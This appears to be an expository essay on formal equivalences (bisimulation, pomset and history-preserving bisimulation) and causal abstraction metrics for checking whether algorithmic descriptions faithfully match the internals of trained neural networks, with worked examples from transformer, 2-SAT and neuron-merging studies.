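A machine with a single comparing unit can check only one pair at a time, but may start with either. Its drawing is the same as the one above, but its second comparison has to wait for the first, while in the side-by-side network neither comparison waits for the other. Bisimulation doesn't distinguish the two, and neither does branching bisimulation, since neither system has silent steps. *Determinism → (event structure isomorphism = step sequence equivalence)* (Vaandrager, 1991) shows that every system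 with parallel events is bisimilar to one with none.

Bisimulation can also wrongly distinguish networks whose variables depend on each other in the same way. Suppose another network compares the first pair in layer 1 and the second pair in layer 2, without using the first result. If we draw it layer by layer, it has only the upper row of arrows, so it isn't bisimilar to the side-by-side network. A causal graph instead has an arrow from each variable to the variables calculated from it. Both networks have the same causal graph, in which L and R each have an arrow to the answer and there is no arrow between them.

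### Splitting one comparison in two

The side-by-side network and the one-unit machine differ once we split a comparison into smaller steps. Suppose L consists of subtracting one object from the other (L1) and checking whether the result is zero (L2). The side-by-side network can then perform L1, R, L2, but the one-unit machine can't, because it has to finish L before it starts R. The two systems were bisimilar before the split, but afterwards they don't even have the same traces.

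In *Equivalence Notions for Concurrent Systems and Refinement of Actions*, van Glabbeek and Goltz use an example of this form to argue against all equivalences based on interleaving. The example also shows why van Glabbeek and Weijland's result about splitting actions is limited to processes without parallel parts.

### Equivalences that record dependence

Van Glabbeek and Goltz keep track of dependence by describing a system as an *event structure*, a set of labelled events with two relations. One relation holds between two events when the first must happen before the second, and the other holds when the two events exclude each other. Two events are concurrent if neither relation holds between them.

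*Step bisimulation*, the simplest improvement on interleaving, lets several concurrent events happen in one step. It distinguishes the side-by-side network, which can perform L and R together, from the one-unit machine, which can't. But it doesn't detect some other differences in dependence. For example, the system (L‖R) + LR may choose at the start to make R depend on L. L‖R can also take any steps that system can then take, so the two are step bisimilar.

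*Pomset bisimulation* does distinguish them. A pomset, short for "partially ordered multiset", is a collection of actions together with the dependencies among them. In a pomset bisimulation, each system must match whole pomsets of the other, not just single actions. Only the second system can perform L followed by an R that depends on it.

Pomset bisimulation has a blind spot of its own, because it compares the dependencies within each move but not those between a move and earlier ones. Let S stand for skipping the second comparison, and consider this pair:

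```
First system:    L(R + S)  +  (L‖R)
Second system:   L(R + S)  +  (L‖R)  +  LR
```

Suppose the second system performs L from its extra part, LR. It can no longer skip, and the R still to come depends on L. The first system can perform L in two ways, but neither leads to the same situation. Skipping is still possible after the L in L(R + S), and although it isn't possible after the L in L‖R, the R there doesn't depend on L. Pomset bisimulation accepts the L in L‖R as a match because the next move is a lone R in both systems.

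*History-preserving bisimulation* rejects it. This equivalence pairs the events that have happened in the two systems, so that paired events have the same labels and the same dependencies. Each new pair must be added without changing the earlier ones. The new R depends on the earlier L in one system but not in the other, so the two R events cannot be paired.

| Pair of systems | Bisimulation | Step | Pomset | History-preserving |
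|---|---|---|---|---|
| L‖R and LR + RL | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| L‖R and (L‖R) + LR | Same | Same | Different | Different |
| The pair with skipping | Same | Same | Same | Different |

Van Glabbeek and Goltz prove that systems equivalent under history-preserving bisimulation stay equivalent when their actions are split, and show that this isn't true of step and pomset bisimulation. History-preserving bisimulation still ignores some details, such as the difference between a and a + a. They don't recommend any one equivalence, and say that the choice should depend on the questions one wants to answer.

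*A Logic for True Concurrency* (Baldan and Crafa, 2011) describes the differences with formulas that can refer to particular events. For example, one formula is true when L can happen, followed by an R that depends on it. The full logic corresponds to *hereditary* history-preserving bisimulation, a stricter version that can also compare several mutually exclusive futures. Its usual definition involves backward moves, like the one De Nicola and colleagues used to arrive at branching bisimulation, but these moves can undo events in any order their dependencies allow, not only along the path taken.

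*Algebraic Laws for True Concurrency* (2016) defines branching pomset bisimulation and branching history-preserving bisimulation, which are versions of these equivalences for systems with silent steps.

### Where the arrows come from

For a single forward pass, the choice among these equivalences hardly matters. Vaandrager calls a system deterministic if no state allows two different events with the same label. If two such systems are step equivalent, their event structures are identical apart from the names of the events, so nearly all the equivalences that record concurrency coincide. Vaandrager's systems have no silent steps, so we first have to leave out the hidden events. With a fixed input and a separate label for each visible event, a forward pass is then deterministic in this sense. To pass the test, the network and the algorithm need only have the same visible events with the same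 dependencies.

This is more demanding than bisimulation, which reduces to comparing traces for deterministic systems. But someone has to specify the dependencies. Vaandrager says that what counts as a causal link is a metaphysical question in general, but that the answer is perfectly clear in many practical situations. In neural networks, however, it is often unclear which links count as causal.

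One option is to infer the dependencies from the network's connections. In a fully connected network, every neuron in layer 2 receives input from every neuron in layer 1. A comparison in layer 2 would then depend on a comparison in layer 1 even if the connecting weights had no effect on its result. The two networks that compare the pairs independently would count as different only because one uses an extra layer.

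The other option is to count only actual influence as dependence. We could overwrite the result of the first comparison and see whether the result of the second changes. If it doesn't, we draw no arrow, and both networks have the same event structure. But causal abstraction already uses this kind of intervention. So pomset and history-preserving bisimulation can compare dependencies once we have them, but we still need causal experiments to find them in a trained network.

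Arrows also mean something different in a network than in an event structure. In an event structure, an arrow from L to R means that R can't happen until L has happened. In a network, R gets a value whatever we do to L, so the arrow has to mean that L affects that value.

### An algebra of transformers

*An Algebra of Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Kang, 2026) applies branching pomset bisimulation to transformers. Its events are 20 kinds of operations on vectors and matrices, plus a condition for choosing between alternatives. The events range in size from adding two numbers or comparing a number with a threshold to a whole multi-head attention operation. Expressions combine these events in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives.

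An *abstraction operator* hides chosen events by renaming them to the silent step τ. The algebra's rules then remove silent steps that make no difference. Wang and colleagues state that the rules are *sound* (any two expressions that can be proved equal are equivalent) and *complete* (any two equivalent expressions can be proved equal). Equivalence here means pomset bisimulation for systems without silent steps and rooted branching pomset bisimulation for systems with them. When there are silent steps, the completeness result covers systems that repeat forever only if they have a certain restricted form.

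They apply the algebra to three transformers that were designed by hand, not trained. The first predicts, for each symbol in a text, the symbol that followed its most recent earlier occurrence, or repeats the current symbol if there was none. For example, it turns ACABDACDCA into ACCBDBAADC. The second outputs two numbers that are both zero exactly when the brackets in its input balance. The third marks the brackets it has matched and handles nesting up to two levels deep.

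Simplified, the analysis of the first transformer looks like this:

```
Full description:   read
                    (embed symbols ‖ embed positions), add
                    (keep ‖ find previous symbol), add
                    (keep ‖ attend), add
                    decode
                    write, then repeat

After hiding:       read, τ, τ, τ, τ, τ, τ, τ, write, then repeat

After simplifying:  read, write, then repeat
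```

The other two transformers reduce to the same form, with different outputs. Wang and colleagues intended this result, because they want to ignore the internal implementation and verify that a transformer has the "desired external behaviors".

Wang and colleagues show that the outputs are correct by working through the calculations, not by using the algebra. Only then do they label the "write" event with the correct output. A lookup table with the same outputs would reduce to the same final line. Recording parallelism doesn't change that line either, because only reading and writing remain visible, and they always happen one after the other.

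### Keeping some events visible

Interpretability has nearly the opposite aim, to describe the internals. The abstraction operator could still be useful because it lets us choose which events to hide. In the first bracket transformer, for example, we could leave three internal events visible: calculating how many more brackets have opened than closed so far, checking whether that number is negative, and averaging the errors found. A network that balanced brackets in another way would then fail to match.

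The algebra's labels make this harder because they identify the kind of operation but not what it calculated. The bracket transformer uses the same averaging operation twice, first for the running balance and then for the errors, and both events have the same label. An interpretation would need labels that tell them apart, and choosing those labels for a trained network would again require an abstraction map.

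The other is that parallel branches advance in lockstep. One of the algebra's rules says

```
a ‖ (b, then c)  =  (a ‖ b), then c
```

In this rule, c depends only on b on the left side, but on both a and b on the right. Wang and colleagues use the rule in their analysis of the bracket transformer, where one branch keeps a copy of the hidden state while another changes the sign of the running balance and then sets negative values to zero. After the rewriting, setting negative values to zero depends on the copying, even though it doesn't need the copy.

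The two sides of the rule have different dependencies, so they would not be equivalent under the usual definition of pomset bisimulation. They are equivalent in the algebra because Wang and colleagues define parallel composition so that both branches move at the same time. This definition may suit hardware that completes one layer before starting the next, but it loses some of the independence that pomsets are meant to record.

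### Copies and reordered layers

Even with the usual definitions, an equivalence that records dependence may be too strict. Suppose a network compares the first pair twice, in separate groups of neurons, and uses the second result as a backup. If both comparisons are visible, the network has two L events and the algorithm has one, so the two are not equivalent under any definition in the table. History-preserving bisimulation treats a + a as equivalent to a, but only one of the two events in a + a happens, whereas the network performs both comparisons. We could hide one of the comparisons, but we would first have to recognise it as a copy.

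Reordering is less of a problem if the arrows represent influence, because moving an independent comparison to another layer then leaves the arrows unchanged. But in large networks, the influence of one part on another may be weak but not zero. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input, so a layer can often compute much of its output without the layers just before it.

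*Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) tests this in a language model with 32 layers. Running layers 17 to 27 in parallel, so that none of them could use the others' results, raised the model's perplexity by 3.1 points. Shuffling layers 15 to 25 raised it by 2.9. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better. Whether a three-point rise is small depends on the starting level; from 6, it would be an increase of about half. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) cites similar findings by Sun and colleagues, in which skipping, reordering or parallelising the middle layers did limited damage on some tasks.

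Layer order matters more in some other models. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) studies models that make predictions from tables of data. Shuffling their layers lowered average accuracy from 80.6% to 65.0%, and reversing them lowered it to 68.2%. The original order gave higher accuracy than the shuffled one on 58 of 60 datasets.

An exact test of dependence treats both cases alike. If even a slight influence counts as an arrow, the language model and its parallel version have completely different structures, although the parallel version may still do much of what the model can do. If weak influences don't count, someone has to choose the threshold below which an influence is ignored.

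Recording dependence fixes a defect in branching bisimulation, which can't represent independence. This matters to someone who plans to edit a network. If the two comparisons are independent, changing the first doesn't affect the second, but a description that lets them run in either order doesn't guarantee this. Causal abstraction already represents which variables depend on which, and also checks their effects on the answer. Pomset and history-preserving bisimulation therefore improve on branching bisimulation more than on causal abstraction, and they are most useful when applied to a few events that someone has chosen to keep visible.

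## Approximate agreement and the inputs it is tested on

If an algorithm matches a network's labelled states on a million inputs but differs at one layer on one more, the two are not bisimilar. Descriptions of trained networks are rarely that exact, so anyone using such a test has to decide how much disagreement to accept and on which inputs.

Small errors add up over a long computation. Suppose an algorithm has 30 steps, and each one matches the network's with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The whole run then matches with probability 0.99^30, or about 74%. If the errors instead all fell on different inputs, only 70% of runs would match at every step.

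The outputs may agree much more often than that, because a later step can make an earlier mistake irrelevant. If the last step only checks whether any of several conditions holds, getting one of them wrong often doesn't change the output.

### Merging neurons

In research on neural networks, "bisimulation" has mostly meant a way of making a network smaller or comparing it with a smaller one. Prabhakar's 2021 definition allows two neurons in the same layer to merge if they meet three conditions:

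- They have the same activation function.
- They have the same bias, the constant that a neuron adds to its inputs.
- They receive the same total weight from each group of merged neurons in the previous layer.

For example, suppose neurons A and B always have the same value v, and that C and D in the next layer take their inputs from them:

```
C = f(1·A + 3·B) = f(4v)
D = f(2·A + 2·B) = f(4v)
```

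C and D are then always equal too, so one neuron can replace them, with a single connection of weight 4 from the neuron that replaces A and B.

Prabhakar's proof that the outputs stay the same also shows that running a layer and then merging gives the same result as merging and then running the merged layer. This is the commuting diagram again, so the match extends to the internals as well as the outputs. But the abstraction is still a neural network, and someone has to work out what its weights do.

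Few neurons in a trained network are likely to meet these conditions exactly, so the approximate version lets biases and total weights differ by up to δ. This creates two new problems. The first is that there may be no single best way to merge neurons. If three neurons have incoming weights of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and δ is 0.2, we can merge the first two or the last two, but not all three. Approximate sameness isn't transitive, which was also the problem with quicksort and insertion sort.

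The other problem is that the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. The error bound at each layer is 2a times the bound at the previous layer, plus a new error b that is proportional to δ. For common activation functions, a is the number of neurons in the widest layer times the largest weight. With 16 neurons per layer and a largest weight of 0.5, 2a is 16, and the bound after three layers is 273b. The actual error may be far smaller, but Prabhakar left experiments on large networks to future work.

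*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) defines two networks as approximately bisimilar with precision ε if their outputs for the same input never differ by more than ε. To find the largest difference, the method pads the shorter network with layers that copy their input unchanged, runs both networks side by side, and subtracts one output from the other. The copying layers look like inert silent steps, but the method never compares the networks' intermediate states. It is meant for replacing a network with a compressed one that is quicker to verify, for instance in aircraft collision avoidance.

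More recent methods also merge neurons for practical reasons:

- *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) sorts neurons into clusters and replaces each cluster with one representative neuron.
- *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) merges neurons whose activations are similar on a sample of inputs, so they may still behave differently on other inputs.
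- *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) merges neurons with similar ranges of values. The smaller network's possible outputs include all of the original's, so a proof that it is safe carries over, as with simulation.

The method in *AI in a vat* (2025) is closer to the original meaning of bisimulation because it merges states, here those of a world model (a simulated environment in which people can test an AI system). The paper warns that merging states that are only roughly equivalent distorts how the simulation responds to the system under test. None of these methods guarantees a description that people can read.

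### Agreement part by part

Palumbo and colleagues intend their axioms for readable descriptions. They divide the network N and the algorithm A into the same number of parts, n. One part of the network can contain several layers, so this grouping partly serves the purpose of silent steps. They use α to translate the network's states into the algorithm's, and a second function, γ, to translate back.

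```
1. Prefix equivalence:         α(N[1..i](x)) = A[1..i](x)
2. Component equivalence:      α(N[1..i](x)) = A[i](α(N[1..i-1](x)))
3. Prefix replaceability:      N(x) = N[i+1..n](γ(A[1..i](x)))
4. Component replaceability:   N(x) = N[i+1..n](γ(A[i](α(N[1..i-1](x)))))
```

Here N[1..i] stands for the first i parts of the network and A[i] for part i of the algorithm. Each equation must hold for every i with probability at least 1 − ε for an input x drawn from a chosen distribution.

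The second axiom is the commuting diagram for one part, with some exceptions allowed. It starts each part of the algorithm from the network's own state, so errors from earlier parts don't count. The first axiom runs the algorithm from the beginning, which lets those errors carry forward. The last two axioms compare only final outputs, after replacing some of the network's parts with the algorithm's. The third replaces everything up to part i, and the fourth replaces only part i.

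Testing the parts separately gives only a weak guarantee about the whole. If each part fails on at most a share ε of inputs, Palumbo and colleagues can guarantee only that the first i parts together fail on at most a share iε. With ε at 0.01, this bound reaches 100% by the hundredth part and so guarantees nothing. For the two replaceability axioms, they can derive even this bound only under strong assumptions, such as that every part of the network is invertible.

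They also sketch two stricter axioms but don't test them. One requires that compiling the algorithm into a network reproduce the original network's weights, and the other requires only that it reproduce the architecture.

### A transformer that solves 2-SAT

2-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of True and False for the variables makes a formula such as "(x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2)" true. Setting x1 to True makes this one true. Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on formulas with ten parenthesized clauses like these and up to five variables. It answered 99.76% of new formulas correctly.

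They describe the network's algorithm in three parts. The first layer reads the text into a list of clauses. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 hidden neurons check the formula against particular assignments from the 32 possible assignments of True and False. The network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

They wrote two versions of the middle part. In the simple version, each neuron has a short list of assignments and is active if any of them makes the formula true. The other version uses small decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active. The table shows upper confidence limits for the error rates:

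| Part | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Check assignments (trees) | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Check assignments (simple) | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Give the answer (trees) | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Give the answer (simple) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

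The trees describe the hidden neurons better, but the simple version predicts the answers better, so a test of outputs and a test of internal states rank the two descriptions in opposite orders. Which description to use depends on whether the goal is to predict answers or to know when a given neuron is active.

The trees' error rate of 18.2% is high partly because it counts a state as wrong if even one of the 34 neurons is wrong. If the errors were independent, each neuron's description would be right about 99.4% of the time. Most of the mistakes then don't change the output of the final "or".

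Palumbo and colleagues also added errors deliberately, replacing each clause in the algorithm's list with a random one 1% of the time. With ten clauses, about 10% of the lists then contained an error. In the version with trees, the prefix error for the middle part rose from 18.2% to 21.2%, and the error in the final answers rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. The component equivalence scores for the later parts stayed the same, because those parts never receive the faulty list in that test.

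All these numbers depend on what counts as a match. The measured error rate for reading the clauses is 84.9% if "x0 or x1" and "x1 or x0" count as different clauses, and zero if they count as the same, as they logically should.

Deciding when to count two states as equal was harder in a second study, of a network that does modular addition. When Palumbo and colleagues rounded the intermediate values to one decimal place, the network's middle state never matched the algorithm's. When they instead counted two states as equal if both had the same effect on everything that followed, the states always matched. This definition comes close to the black box, which also groups states by what they lead to. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that it limits how well the first two axioms can check the internals.

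### Systems whose correct description is known

Nobody knows the correct description of most trained networks, so it is hard to tell whether a metric gives correct descriptions better scores. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested more than thirty metrics on ten well-understood simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, an old microprocessor, and a transformer whose weights were compiled from a short program. The paper fixed the abstraction map for each system by hand, then checked whether each metric could distinguish the correct description from deliberately broken ones. Metrics based on interventions did this most reliably.

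They also built six small tests in which the wrong description either can't be detected in ordinary runs or fails only under particular interventions. IIA detected two of the six. One that it missed looks like this:

```
System:              m = 2x      z = m + 3
Wrong description:   m = 3x      z = (2/3)m + 3
```

The system and the description both give z = 2x + 3. If we copy m from a run with x = 5, m is 10 in the system and 15 in the description, and both give z = 13. The error appears only if we set m to the same number in both. For example, with m = 6, the system gives z = 9 and the description gives z = 7.

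Even this is an error only because the abstraction map α equates the system's m with the description's m. If α multiplied the system's m by 1.5, the description would be correct.

Méloux and colleagues propose a metric, the *causal abstraction error* (CAE), which detected all six failures. It sets one or more variables to values from their whole range, makes the matching change in the other model, and averages the distance between the results. It also overwrites the parts of the system that the description leaves out, which should have no effect if those parts are irrelevant.

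In one test, the description contains only x, m and y, with y copying m. The system also has two variables, a and b, and calculates y as "m or (exactly one of a and b)". The part in parentheses is never true in ordinary runs, so this backup path can affect y only if someone overwrites a or b. Versions of CAE that don't overwrite either variable miss it.

Méloux and colleagues designed both the metric and the six tests, which makes the perfect score less impressive. Only two of their main systems have any left-out parts to overwrite, and the only neural network among them is the compiled one. CAE also takes the abstraction map as given, so a map contrived for the test could pass it.

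### States that no real input produces

In another of the six tests, a variable M can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but real inputs only set it to 0 or 2. The system's output switches on when M is at least 2, but the wrong description puts the threshold at 1. The two disagree only when M is 1, which happens only if someone intervenes.

IIA detected this failure, presumably because the benchmark's version can insert values that no real run produces. Ordinary interchange interventions would never set M to 1.

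Pîslar and colleagues point out that the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which interventions to test, so it doesn't settle whether this counts as an error. One argument for interchange interventions is that the source input and the algorithm together determine what an inserted value means, whereas a value that no input produces has only the meaning that α assigns to it. But even interchange interventions can combine values from different inputs into a state that no input produces, as in the network that outputs the larger of two numbers.

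Bisimulation suggests a way to decide, because it compares two systems from their initial states, so states that no path reaches make no difference. M = 1 is irrelevant if we leave interventions out of the transition system. If we include them as visible moves, the description also has to be right about the new states that each allowed intervention makes reachable.

Testing more widely can still be justified, because researchers only see a sample of inputs. A backup path that never operates in the sample might operate on a later input, and overwriting hidden states could reveal the path before that happens.

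Wider tests can also make a good description look bad. In the test with M, overwriting the left-out variables sometimes pushed the correctly described system into unusual states too, which raised the correct description's error and made it harder to distinguish from the wrong one.

The 2-SAT study shows how much the choice of artificial state can matter. γ translates "this neuron is active" back into an activation of 2, although the network's own neurons often stay below that. When Palumbo and colleagues used a lower value, replacing the first two parts changed the network's answer in up to 24.9% of cases with the trees, compared with 1.3% before. They suggest that the network sometimes needs several moderately active neurons to reach the answer "satisfiable". If so, the last part only roughly follows the rule "answer yes if any neuron is active", and tests with the higher value don't reveal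 the difference.

Testing one part at a time can also miss mistakes. If a network computes something twice, replacing one copy with a wrong description may not affect the output, because the other copy still works. Replacing both copies with their descriptions at once would expose the mistake. Palumbo and colleagues draft an axiom that covers such combinations, but nobody can check it efficiently in its current form.

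### Different algorithms for different inputs

Average error also doesn't show where the errors are. An algorithm that fails on 1% of inputs might fail occasionally on every kind of input, or always on one rare kind. In the second case, we could say that the description doesn't apply to that kind. Each input has its own path through the network, so removing the inputs on which a labelled description fails leaves an exact bisimulation.

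Pîslar and colleagues took a similar approach with causal abstraction. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers X, Y and Z between 1 and 10. The model might add X and Y first, or Y and Z, or X and Z. They used distributed alignment search to look for each of these partial sums in every layer.

Up to layer 4, the three numbers were separate, and by layer 11 only the complete sum remained. In between, each partial sum fitted only some of the time. X + Y fitted best, probably because the model processes the input from left to right, so Z isn't available when it processes Y.

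Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the network represents different quantities for different inputs. Their *combined* model therefore uses different algorithms for different inputs. For some inputs, it may use none and predict only the output. Assigning more inputs to an algorithm with intermediate steps makes the description more informative but usually lowers its IIA. On this task and one in Boolean logic, combined models explained more inputs than any single algorithm at every level of IIA.

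However, the partial scores in the middle layers don't quite prove that the model uses different algorithms on different inputs. They could also arise if the model stores a blurred mixture of several sums on every input. A combined model is also more likely to fit by chance, since each input can be assigned to whichever algorithm happens to work. The rule that assigns inputs to algorithms should therefore also have to work on new inputs.

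### What checking costs

Standard algorithms for finding bisimulations need a finite list of states, which is practical for addition on a 59-hour clock but not for most tasks. Even the 2-SAT task allows up to 10^20 formulas.

Prabhakar avoids this problem by examining weights instead of states. Checking a proposed merger takes time proportional to the number of connections in the network, and finding the smallest merged network is also feasible. But this doesn't help match a network with an algorithm.

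If someone has already proposed an abstraction map, we can check an algorithm by running it and the network on the same input and comparing their states. This takes only one forward pass per input. The result is a statistical estimate. In the 2-SAT study, about 80,000 test formulas produced no mismatches, which gave 95% confidence that the error rate for reading clauses was below 0.004% for formulas drawn in the same way.

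As a rule of thumb, n tests without a mismatch put the error rate below about 3/n. Méloux and colleagues found that 30 interventions were usually enough to tell a broken description from a correct one, but 30 tests without a mismatch can't rule out an error rate of 9%.

Rarer errors took more tests to detect in an experiment on compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a list. The wrong description failed only when the first number was the smallest, which happens less often in longer lists. The number of tests needed to detect the error grew in proportion to the length of the list, at about 2.5 tests per item. The number of tests depended on how rare the error was, not on the size of the network.

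By the same reasoning, an error that affects one input in a million takes millions of random tests to find. Random testing also gives little protection against someone deliberately searching for that input. Formal verification can cover every input in a region, but methods such as the one in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* prove claims about a network's outputs, not about the algorithm it uses.
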